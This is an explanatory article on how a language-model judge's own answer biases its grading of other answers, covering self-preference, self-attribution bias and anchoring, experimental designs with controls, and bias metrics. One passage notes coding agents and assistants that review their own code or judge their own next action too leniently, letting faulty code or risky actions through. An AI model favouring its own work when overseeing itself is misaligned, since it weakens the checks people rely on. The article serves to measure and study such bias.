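# Does a language model's own answer bias its judgement of other answers?

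## How a model's own answer can enter its judgement of others

A judge is a language model used to score, rank or accept answers, most of which come from other language models. Developers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for "large language model". They reported that GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

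A judge can usually answer the question itself, and its answer may differ from the candidate answer it has to grade. Suppose a bus sets off with 20 passengers, and at the first stop six get off and three get on. The judge calculates that 17 are still aboard, but the candidate answer is 11, from a model that subtracted both numbers. The judge might reject 11 because it followed the working and found the error, or only because 11 is not 17. The verdict is correct either way. But suppose the question said that three more passengers got off, and the judge misread it and still got 17. The correct answer is now 11, and the judge would reject it if it relied on the mismatch, whereas checking the working would give it some chance of catching its own mistake. Current models don't get sums this easy wrong, but the example stands in for problems at the edge of what a judge can do.

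### Scoring, comparing and ranking

Judges work in three formats. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer or just accepts or rejects it. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues noted a weakness in each of these two formats. Absolute scores shift when the judge model changes and can miss small differences between answers. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950.

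A judge can rank all the answers at once instead of comparing each pair separately. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical question answering, each judge scores every answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria and also ranks all the answers, including its own, without ties. A ranking of *J* answers therefore gives *J* − 1 comparisons between the judge's own answer and another answer. The ranking need not match the scores the judge has just given.

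How a model's own answer can affect its judgement depends on the evaluation format. When the model grades a single answer by someone else, it can use its own answer only as a standard. When it judges a pair or a list, its own answer can also be one of the candidates.

A judge that accepts or rejects answers has two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. A single accuracy figure doesn't show these rates separately, and the judge's own answer can raise one while lowering the other.

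### Four ways in

A model's own answer enters most visibly as one of the candidates the model is judging. On the bus problem, the judge would see 17 and 11 side by side. The 17 would be its own output from an earlier, separate call, though the prompt need not reveal that. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) set up this situation with news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. A model chose the better of two summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, without being told who the other author was. The researchers asked twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the model's confidence, because these judges often changed their pick when the order changed.

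A judge's own answer can also be included in the prompt as the reference answer, the standard against which the judge compares the candidate. Reference answers normally come from a person or a dataset, but Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had each judge solve the question first and then used that solution as the reference. Answer-first judging is similar in that the judge commits to an answer before it uses the candidate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a version in which the judge accepts a candidate only if their final answers match, so a judge that answered 17 rejects a candidate that answered 11, however good the candidate's working is.

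Sometimes the model's own answer is already in the conversation. For example, a user asks the bus question, the model replies 17, and the user then pastes in a colleague's answer of 11 and asks the model to grade it. The model's earlier reply is part of the text on which its verdict depends, even though nobody told it to treat that reply as a standard. In other cases, the user asks the model to judge the earlier reply itself, as when a coding assistant writes a patch and the user then asks whether the patch is correct.

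Finally, a model's own answer may be unwritten, existing only as what the model would have said. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this case by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones and telling judges to grade by the reference supplied. Judges often rejected candidate answers that matched the wrong reference, but this problem nearly disappeared when the wrong reference was the judge's own answer. So a judge can favour its own unwritten answer over the instructions it was given. It can also give its own answer too little weight. Zheng and colleagues showed that GPT-4 misjudged answers to an elementary maths problem that it solved when asked separately, because the answers it was judging misled it.

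### Two things people mean by an external judge

An external judge is a natural remedy for all this, but the term can refer to two different comparisons. One uses an outside judge, meaning a different model from the one that wrote the candidate answer. The other uses the same model in the no-answer condition, meaning a fresh context in which the model has not been asked for its own answer or shown it.

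Replacing the judge with an outside model changes several things at once. The outside judge may have more or less relevant knowledge, mark more harshly, or favour a different style, and any of these could explain a gap between its score and the first judge's. The outside judge also still has its own answer. For example, the judge whose own answer is 17 is already an outside judge of the other model's 11.

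Clearing the context while keeping the same model holds its knowledge and preferences fixed, so a change in the verdict suggests that the answer in the conversation or prompt had an effect. But a model that reasons before giving a verdict may well work out its own answer even when none is in the context. Neither comparison therefore guarantees a judge with no answer of its own.

### Four effects with similar names

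Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answer higher than the answer's quality warrants. Panickssery and colleagues use the term when a model scores its own text higher although human annotators consider the texts equally good. A model that ranks its own answer first because it is the best answer is not showing self-preference. This is a real possibility, because *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models that solve tasks better also tend to judge them better. Older work, including that of Zheng and colleagues, calls the effect "self-enhancement bias".

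Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text that others wrote. Panickssery and colleagues stress that "self" is an empirical label here and doesn't imply that the model has a self-concept. On their definitions, self-recognition and self-preference can each occur without the other. A judge that writes tersely and gives terse answers high marks will over-rate its own work without identifying it, and will over-rate other writers' terse answers by the same amount. Another judge might recognise its own summary from a phrase it often uses and still score it exactly as a human reader would.

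Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, define the bias as a judge rating the same action more favourably when the set-up implies that the judge produced it. They keep the content the same but change where it appears, for example by moving it from the user's message to an earlier assistant turn. The content's style and quality therefore cannot explain a change in the rating.

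This bias can appear without self-preference, and even without authorship. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each pick 20 story ingredients from a fixed pool of 200 sentences, which left no writing style to recognise. With no labels, self-preference disappeared once they controlled for the quality of the picks and the harshness of the judges. When a label called a set "your own selection", scores rose whoever had made it. (Khullar and colleagues found that openly stating authorship did little in their own tasks, so how the attribution reaches the judge seems to matter.)

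Anchoring is the pull of an earlier answer or number on a later judgement, beyond the information it carries. Suppose a judge gets nine in ten problems of a given kind right, and its own answer to one of them is 17. It then has good reason to doubt a candidate's answer of 11. Any doubt that remains after it has checked the candidate's steps and found them sound is anchoring. The earlier answer doesn't have to be the judge's own. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which judges moved towards earlier scores attached to an item, even when told to disregard them.

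The term "anchoring" is easy to misread here, because Zhou uses it for the pull of the *candidate* on the judge, as when fluent working for 11 draws a judge away from the 17 it would otherwise have reached. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, argues that a judge that answers first replaces this anchor with its own answer.

### Where the ideas come from

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in people in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In one experiment, participants saw a wheel of fortune produce a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Another experiment is closer to the judge's situation because the anchor came from the participants' own unfinished work. Students had five seconds to estimate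 the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 when the numbers were shown in descending order and 512 when they were shown in ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

Choice-supportive bias is a distortion of memory in favour of what one chose. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (2000), Mather, Shafir and Johnson had students choose between two job candidates, blind dates or roommates, each with good and bad features, and later asked them which option each feature had belonged to. The students attributed more of the good features to the option they had picked. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather misled some participants about which option they had chosen. These participants remembered the option they *believed*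 they had chosen more favourably, much as a false label affects a judge. In *Remembering chosen and assigned options*, the effect was absent when participants were assigned an option.

Khullar and colleagues cite this research as a parallel to self-attribution bias. The parallel is loose because these students were reconstructing something from memory, while a model acting as a judge can normally read the text it is judging.

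### When the judge is right and when it is wrong

Whether a judge's own answer helps it assess a candidate's answer depends on whether each is correct. Lin and colleagues sort questions by whether the judge's own answer is correct and whether the candidate's is, and separately record whether the verdict was correct. The table shows what happens in each combination if the judge gives its own answer too much weight.

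| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge right** | Usually no error, because the answers agree. Where a question has several good answers, the judge may reject or mark down one that differs from its own. | The judge correctly rejects. It may still deny credit for steps that were sound. |
| **Judge wrong** | False rejection: the judge turns down a correct answer because it differs. | False acceptance if both made the same mistake. If their mistakes differ, the judge correctly rejects for a bad reason. |

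Letting a judge rely on its own answer helps in the top right cell, where a judge that keeps its correct answer of 17 will reject a persuasive 11. It does harm mostly in the bottom row, where the judge's own answer is wrong. How often that happens depends on the judge's solve accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly itself.

Whether a judge should reject answers that differ from its own depends on how accurate it and the candidate are, as an invented example shows. Take 100 questions, and assume that the judge and the candidate err independently and never give the same wrong answer. If the judge solves 90 and the candidate 60, they disagree on 46, and the candidate is right on only 6 of those, so rejecting mismatches is a good policy. If the judge solves 50 and the candidate 80, they disagree on 60 and the candidate is right on 40 of them, so the same policy is wrong for two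 thirds of the answers it rejects. Real models share training data and make some of the same mistakes, and a judge that rejects only mismatches will accept a wrong answer that matches its own.

### What depends on it

Benchmarks often report the share of answers that a judge passes. Zhou breaks this pass rate down as *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*, where *a* is the candidate's true accuracy, *r* the false rejection rate and *f* the false acceptance rate. With *a* at 60%, *r* at 10% and *f* at 20%, the pass rate is 62%. This is close to the true accuracy because the 6 false rejections and 8 false acceptances in every 100 verdicts mostly cancel out. The errors may not cancel equally for every system on a leaderboard. If a judge accepts only answers that match its own, a candidate that answered everything correctly would score exactly the judge's solve accuracy, so the pass rate could not show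 that the candidate was better than the judge.

Several methods for training models without human labels reward a model for answers that a judge, often the same model, approves. This also rewards any mistakes the judge accepts, and Zhou found that it can raise the share of answers the judge approves while true accuracy stays flat. Having the judge answer the question first prevents many of those mistakes from being rewarded, but if the judge's own answer is wrong, the model can learn to give that answer.

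The problem is most direct when a model reviews its own work. Khullar and colleagues point to coding agents that review their own code changes and assistants that decide whether their own next action is safe. If the model is too lenient, faulty code or a risky action goes through, possibly without any other review.

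## How to test whether the judge's own answer changed the verdict

When a judge rejects a correct answer that differs from its own, a tester can check whether its own answer was the cause by having it grade the same candidate answers several times, changing only what it sees of its own answer. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for twelve biases this way in *Justice or Prejudice?*. They altered one thing in the judge's prompt, asked again, and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. In one test, they told the judge to solve the question independently before comparing the answers. They also repeated the unaltered prompt, since judges change some verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. If a judge kept 95% of its verdicts on the repeat and 80% after the alteration, the alteration would account for changes in roughly 15% of verdicts.

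A changed verdict may be a better one, though, because solving the bus problem before grading may help the judge catch an error it would otherwise have missed. So the tester also needs to know which verdicts were correct, and whether the judge's own answer and the candidate's answer were correct.

### Sorting the questions

The tester first gives the judge each question in a fresh context, with no candidate answer, and stores the judge's answer and working. The tester then checks the judge's and the candidate's final answers against the correct ones and sorts each question into one of the four cells set out earlier, depending on whether the judge, the candidate, both or neither were right.

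Splitting the questions only by whether the judge answered them correctly can mislead. When Lin and colleagues first did this, all eleven of their judges graded better on questions they had answered correctly. The four-way split suggested a different explanation, which is that the judges accept too many answers. On average, the share of answers accepted exceeded the share that were correct by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the judge. Such judges look accurate when most candidate answers are right, which tends to be on the easier questions that the judge also solves.

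A judge that solves a problem four times in five will sometimes miss it by chance, then probably get it right when it answers again. If the test stores only one answer per question, this makes answer-first judging look more effective than it is. Collecting several answers and keeping only the questions the judge misses every time reduces this problem. The answers should also come from the same model version that does the grading, because a test that uses text from other sources could miss most of the effect. Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias was strongest when models rated actions they had just generated, and much weaker or absent when the actions came from other models or people.

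Some answers never finish because the model reaches its output limit. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions was 84.0% counting only finished answers, and 62.6% counting unfinished ones as unsolved. Unfinished answers belong in the solve accuracy, but those questions drop out of the comparison because the tester has no finished answer to show the judge.

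### The five conditions

The judge now grades the same candidate answers under five conditions, each time in a fresh context. The table uses the harder version of the bus problem, in which six passengers get off and then three more get off. The candidate's answer of 11 is correct, and the judge's stored answer is 17.

| Condition | What the judge sees besides the question and the candidate's 11 |
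|---|---|
| No answer | Nothing |
| Answer first | An instruction to solve the question before grading, followed by whatever the judge then writes |
| Own reference | The stored 17 with its working, introduced as the judge's own |
| Other reference | Another model's wrong answer, say 14, with its working, introduced as another model's |
| Relabelled | The stored 17 with its working, introduced as another model's |

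Comparing the answer-first condition with the no-answer condition shows the effect of making the judge solve each question before grading. This effect combines extra reasoning with commitment to an answer. If the judge writes something other than 17 this time, the question should still stay in its original cell, because self-correction is part of the effect of answering first.

The own-reference condition removes that variation by fixing the answer in advance. Its difference from the no-answer condition is the whole effect of putting the judge's stored answer in the prompt. A wrong answer by anyone might have had the same effect, so this difference alone isn't evidence of favouritism. The other-reference condition measures that more general effect, and only the gap between the own-reference and other-reference conditions comes from the answer being the judge's own.

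The relabelled condition separates that gap into the effect of stated authorship and the effect of the text. It uses the same text as the own-reference condition under a different label, so any difference between those two conditions comes from the stated authorship. Any difference between it and the other-reference condition, which has the same label, comes from the wording of the text or the particular mistake in it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) made a similar change in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, and found that a model's reluctance to abandon a visible earlier answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to a different model.

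The no-answer condition needs careful reading, because the judge still has whatever it knows. Chen and colleagues model a judge as silently solving the question and accepting the candidate only if the two answers match. A judge that worked purely like this would reject nearly every correct candidate on the questions it gets wrong, even with nothing in the prompt, and showing it its own answer would add almost nothing. So a small gap between conditions could mean that the judge's answer has no influence, or that it already had its full influence unwritten. The rejection rate in the no-answer condition helps to tell these apart, since silent matching would push it towards 100%. (Chen and colleagues note that the candidate's working may also help the judge solve the question, which would pull the rate back down.)

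### Why another model's answer has to be in the test

The other-reference condition is the most important of the five and the easiest to leave out. A reference can change a judge's verdict even when it is correct and written by a person. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge looked for factual errors in summaries of articles and was given a correct human-written summary of the same article as a reference. The reference led the judge to mark correct sentences as errors. When the judge did not have the article, the reference did not help. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect items, was 0.552 with the reference alone and 0.565 with neither the reference nor the article. On questions with a single correct answer, replacing the background passage with a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.852 to 0.919.

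In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) applied the same logic to self-preference. When they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, most of the apparent favouritism disappeared. The judge in that study was comparing two answers, but the same reasoning applies when an answer is used as a reference.

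The two wrong answers must also be about equally plausible. Lee and colleagues chose their wrong references in two ways, drawing an answer of the same type at random from the dataset or having GPT-5 write a plausible one. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in grading by the supplied reference fell by 48.7 points with the random answers and by 22.0 with the plausible ones. A judge can easily dismiss an implausible reference, so if the tester compares the judge's own mistake with an implausible one, the judge's mistake will look especially influential merely because it is more plausible.

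Real mistakes by other models on the same question are therefore better than invented ones, preferably with similar length and a similar amount of working to the judge's own answer. It helps to collect some mistakes that reach the same wrong answer as the judge and some that reach a different one. If the judge and the other model both answered 17, any remaining gap must come from wording or authorship, but if the other model answered 14, the gap may also come from the judge finding 17 more convincing.

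All three conditions with a reference need the same instruction, including a warning that the reference may be wrong. Otherwise, a judge that rejects 11 because the reference is 17 is only following the prompt. Lee and colleagues scored verdicts against the reference supplied, so their accuracy figures don't give false rejection rates in the sense used here. Their results also depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o's 48.7-point drop shrank to 34.1 points under a more direct instruction and grew to 66.2 when the judge reasoned step by step.

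### A constructed example

Suppose there are 200 questions that the judge got wrong and the candidate got right, so every rejection of the candidate's answer is a mistake.

| Condition | Correct answers rejected | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| Other reference | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Own reference | 110 of 200 | 55% |

In the middle row, where the reference is another model's wrong answer, the drop is already 30 points. Only 5 points of the 35-point drop therefore come from the reference being the judge's own. Without the middle row, a reader would naturally attribute all 35 points to the judge's bias toward its own answer.

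The 5-point difference may be due to chance. If the two rates came from separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √[(0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 200], or about 5 points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −5 to +15, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one three times the estimate. The 30-point effect is much clearer, with an interval from about 21 to 39.

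How many questions would it take? The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For two separate groups with rejection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed in each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With rates of 55% and 50%, the formula gives about 1,560 questions per condition. With 200 per condition, the power is only about 17%.

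Pairing reduces that number. If the judge grades the same 200 candidates under both conditions, the tester can compare the two verdicts on each question, and questions with the same verdict twice drop out of the comparison. Suppose the verdict differs on 30 questions, with 20 rejected only under the judge's own reference and 10 only under the other model's. The net difference is still 10 questions, or 5 points, but much of the noise has gone. The gain depends on how often the verdicts differ:

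| Questions where the two verdicts differ | 95% interval for the 5 points, with 200 questions | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (verdicts unrelated) | −4.8 to 14.8 | about 1,560 |
| 30% | −2.6 to 12.6 | about 930 |
| 15% | −0.3 to 10.3 | about 460 |
| 10% | 0.7 to 9.3 | about 310 |

A small pilot can estimate the figure in the first column. Even the favourable rows may require a large benchmark, because these counts include only questions that the judge gets wrong and the candidate gets right. If the judge solves 80% of a benchmark and the candidate is right on half of the rest, one question in ten qualifies, so 460 usable questions require a benchmark of 4,600. Stronger judges leave fewer usable questions. Lin and colleagues sampled 100 elementary maths problems and scored each judge's grading on the problems that judge had missed. The scores ranged from 0 to 91 out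 of 100, probably because strong judges missed so few problems.

Pairing answers to the same question also controls for difficulty. The judge and the candidate both tend to get hard questions wrong, so a judge could appear to tell right answers from wrong ones just by giving low marks on hard questions, without reading the answers. Chen and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet scored a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On factual questions, the figure was 0.86 across all answers but 0.74 when they compared only answers to the same question.

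The tester should choose the main comparison before looking at the results. Five conditions make ten pairs, and comparing each pair in four cells gives forty comparisons. At the 5% level, about two of them would look significant even if the judge's answer never mattered. The report should still include the other cells, because a rise in rejections is an improvement where the judge was right and the candidate was wrong.

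### Controls

Order matters whenever the judge sees two candidates. In *CodeHOI* (2026), four recent judges, two Claude and two GPT models, compared pairs of computer-generated scenes of hands handling objects. Reversing the order changed between 11.7% and 20.0% of their preferences, about two to four times the 5-point effect in the example. The tester can randomise the order or, better, run both orders and average the results, as Roytburg and colleagues did. When the judge sees only one candidate, the candidate and the reference should appear in the same order in every condition.

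Each candidate answer also needs several verdicts. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is meant to remove randomness, doesn't guarantee a stable result. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) reports that judges' estimates of whether a program would be accepted differed between identical submissions at that setting. Repeating the no-answer condition shows how many verdicts change even when the judge's own answer isn't added.

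Five verdicts on each of 200 questions are not 1,000 independent observations. Chen and colleagues account for this with a bootstrap clustered by question. They draw whole questions at random with replacement, keeping all the verdicts for each one, then recalculate the result. They repeat this many times to see how much the result varies. More verdicts per question reduce the noise on each question, but they don't substitute for more questions.

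The candidate's authorship should stay hidden in every condition, so that only the label on the reference varies. One of the twelve biases that Ye and colleagues describe is a change in judgement when the prompt gives a well-known model's name instead of an alias. A judge may still recognise its own prose under another model's label, in which case the relabelled condition will understate the effect of authorship.

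The judge's prompt also needs to include the content of the candidate answer. In an early version of their test, Chen and colleagues gave the judge the letter of a multiple-choice answer without the text of the option. The judge appeared unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it had no answer text to assess.

The best truth labels don't depend on a model's opinion. A program can compare a number or a multiple-choice answer with the answer key, and can run code against tests. Short free-text answers are harder to grade, because a list of accepted answers may be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading 624 answers against such lists wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66.

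Answer-key errors that fail correct answers are especially damaging to this test. If the key wrongly fails the judge's own answer, the question is grouped with those the judge got wrong, and showing the judge that answer gives it a correct reference instead of a wrong one. If the key wrongly fails the candidate answer, a judge that accepts it is recorded as making a false acceptance. Someone should check a sample of the supposed mistakes by hand before the grading starts.

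### Where there is no truth label

Essays, advice and most summaries have no answer key, but the tester can still check whether the verdicts change between the no-answer, answer-first and own-reference conditions. If rejections rise from 20% to 55% when the judge sees its own answer, then adding that answer changed the verdicts. Without an answer key, though, the tester can't tell whether the judge got worse. In the constructed example, the extra rejections were all mistakes because every candidate was right, but the same rise would have been an improvement if every candidate had been wrong.

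The other-reference condition is also much less useful here, because the tester can't choose an equally good or equally bad answer without some measure of quality. If the judge's own essay changes the verdict more than another model's essay does, the reason may be that it is the better essay.

Agreement among other models is weak evidence that a label is correct. Roytburg and colleagues labelled some open-ended tasks by a majority vote of three outside judges, and they warn that such labels are not a definitive standard and may be biased. If the outside judges make the same mistake as the tested judge, the label will repeat it. The four judges in *CodeHOI* agreed with one another on 67.5% to 84.2% of pairs, but shared preferences could explain that agreement as easily as accuracy could. A judge's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*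 (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with human ratings.

Human experts can label the answers without knowing which condition each one belongs to. It is cheaper to take an answer that experts have already approved and plant a single error in a copy of it. The tester then knows which version is worse, even if nobody could describe a perfect answer. However, the results cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

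## Measuring whether a judge ranks its own answer too high

When the judge's own answer is one of the candidates, the simplest measure of self-preference is the raw win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer:

raw win rate = comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer / all comparisons

A judge with a raw win rate of 70% may be biased, or it may have written the better answer 70% of the time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* tested eleven judges and found that those that solved the tasks more accurately had higher raw win rates, with correlations of 0.80 on maths problems, 0.82 on factual questions and 0.77 on programming tasks. Unbiased judges that could recognise the better answer would produce the same pattern.

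Comparing average scores has the same flaw. In the story-ingredient experiment described earlier, Chae and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections on a seven-point scale, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best, so Kimi's high scores for them could reflect their quality rather than bias.

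A judge can overrate its own poor answer and still rank it below most of the others, so a low win rate isn't evidence that the judge is fair. A better measure needs an estimate of how often the judge's answer deserved to win.

### Comparing the judge's picks with the truth

An answer key gives that estimate directly. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* tested eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions were 500 maths problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions sampled from MMLU, which covers many subjects, and short programming tasks from MBPP+. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers also counted a tie when a judge picked a different answer in each order.

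The informative questions are those where exactly one of the two answers is correct. Suppose the judge is right on *R* of them and picks its own answer on *p* of those. On the other *W* questions the judge is wrong, and it picks its own answer on *q* of them. Then

legitimate share = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

harmful rate = *q* / *W*

The legitimate share is the proportion of the judge's picks of its own answer that were correct. The harmful rate is the proportion of its wrong answers that it picked over a correct one. Both can be high. For example, a judge might answer 190 questions correctly and pick its own answer on 180 of them, then answer 10 incorrectly and pick its own answer on 8. Its legitimate share would be 96% (180 of 188) and its harmful rate 80% (8 of 10).

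Qwen2.5-72B had similar results on MATH500, with a legitimate share of 97.3% and a harmful rate of 86.2%. Its raw win rate was 55.2%. Across the eleven judges, those with higher solve accuracy on maths and factual questions also tended to have higher harmful rates, meaning they were more likely to back their own answer when it was wrong. The researchers interpret this as overconfidence.

But the 86.2% comes from very few questions. It is an unweighted average over seven opponents, and the rate was 100% against five of them, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral Small. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced the experiment, they had only 20 wrong answers from this judge.

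Ties also seem to be counted differently in the raw and harmful rates. Qwen2.5-3B picked its own answer over GPT-4o's on 6 of the 500 maths problems, a raw rate of 1.2%. Its harmful rate against GPT-4o was 36.3%, which 6 or fewer picks cannot produce. This makes the gap between a judge's raw rate and its harmful rate hard to interpret.

A deeper problem with treating the harmful rate as bias is that it doesn't show what the judge would have done with another model's mistake. A strong model's few mistakes tend to fall on the hardest questions, where it might struggle to judge any model's answer.

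### When there is no answer key

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, extended the comparison to open-ended tasks by using other models' verdicts in place of an answer key. Three outside judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) voted on each pair, and the majority verdict became the "gold judgement". The DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

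DBG score = win rate of the judge's answers by its own verdicts − their win rate by the gold judgements

Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time. The gold judges picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so its DBG score is −2.2 points, which doesn't indicate a preference for itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked its own answers more often than the gold judges did, 96.6% of the time compared with 88.0%. The 96.6% excludes almost half of the pairs, because Haiku's pick changed on those when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

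The score comes from a simple model of judging. Let δ be the gap in quality between the judge's answer and the other one, and let *b* be the judge's bias towards its own. The judge then picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ), so

DBG score = average of [σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)]

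Subtracting σ(δ) does not completely remove the effect of quality, because the curve flattens near 0 and 1. If the two answers are equally good, a bias of 0.5 raises the probability by 12.2 points, from 50.0% to 62.2%. If the judge's answer is much better, with δ = 3, the same bias raises it by only 1.8 points, from 95.3% to 97.1%. DBG scores are therefore comparable only between judges whose opponents are about equally close to them in quality. For example, QwQ-32B scored 0.6 points against Llama-3.1-70B, but the gold judges favoured its answers 92.4% of the time, so its score could not have exceeded 7.6 points.

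The gold judgements are imperfect too. Chen and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, and the people agreed with the gold judgement on 74 of them. Most of the disagreements cancelled out, so the overall win rates were closer: the larger model won 63% of comparisons according to the people and 66% according to the gold judges. Because the DBG score uses only overall win rates, random errors in the gold judgements have little effect on it, but a preference shared by the three gold judges would shift it.

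The score also counts every departure from the gold judgements as bias, including those caused by guessing. Suppose a judge's answers deserve to win 8% of the time, but it can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks at random. It will choose its own answer 50% of the time and get a DBG score of 42 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest judge in the study, scored 41.7 against Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14B version scored 2.1. The researchers concluded that larger models are less biased, but the same figures could mean that larger models guess less.

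### Holding the answer fixed and changing the judge

Another way to remove the effect of merit is to compare what different judges do with the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* did this with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. The main measure is

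Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the judge that wrote the answer

Rank 1 is best, so a positive Answer Rank Bias means the judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. If the outside judges rank an answer 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, their average is 5. If the judge that wrote the answer ranks it 3, its Answer Rank Bias is 5 − 3 = +2 places.

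Across all judges and questions, the average bias was +1.22 places, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26. All eight judges had a positive bias. The table also gives the Answer Score Bias, which is the judge's average score (out of 5) for its own answer minus the outside judges' average score for that answer. The two columns of average ranks are calculated from the study's win rates and mean ranks.

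| Judge | Outside judges' rank for its answers | Its own rank for them | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
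| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest raw win rate by its own verdicts, but the quality of its answers explains most of this, since the outside judges also placed them near the top. GPT-5.6 Sol has a lower win rate by its own verdicts but three times the rank bias of Claude Opus 5, because the other judges thought its answers were about average. The two Qwen judges rank their own answers low, though not quite as low as the other judges do.

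The rank measure may make Opus look fairer than it is. Outside judges gave its answers an average rank of 2.0, so Opus could rank them only about one place higher on average, and it came very close to doing that. A judge with mediocre answers could move its own up much further.

Score and rank results differ most for GPT-5.6 Terra. It scored its own answers 0.75 points *lower* than the outside judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers, probably because it marks strictly. If it gives its own answer 3.5 and the rest about 3, while other judges give all of them about 4.2, it will seem to underrate its answer by score and overrate it by rank. Conversely, Qwen 3.5 122B had one of the largest score biases, but its answers were so far behind that generous marks barely improved their rank. Ranks are the better measure here because a judge's strictness doesn't affect them.

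The measured bias of 1.22 places slightly overstates how far judges move their own answers up. The ranks in a list always add up to the same total, so moving one answer up pushes others down. If every judge moves its own answer up by *x* places, the other seven answers on its list drop by *x*/7 on average. Each answer therefore gains *x* places from its own judge and loses an average of *x*/7 from the outside judges, so the measured bias is *x* + *x*/7. When this equals 1.22, *x* is about 1.07 places.

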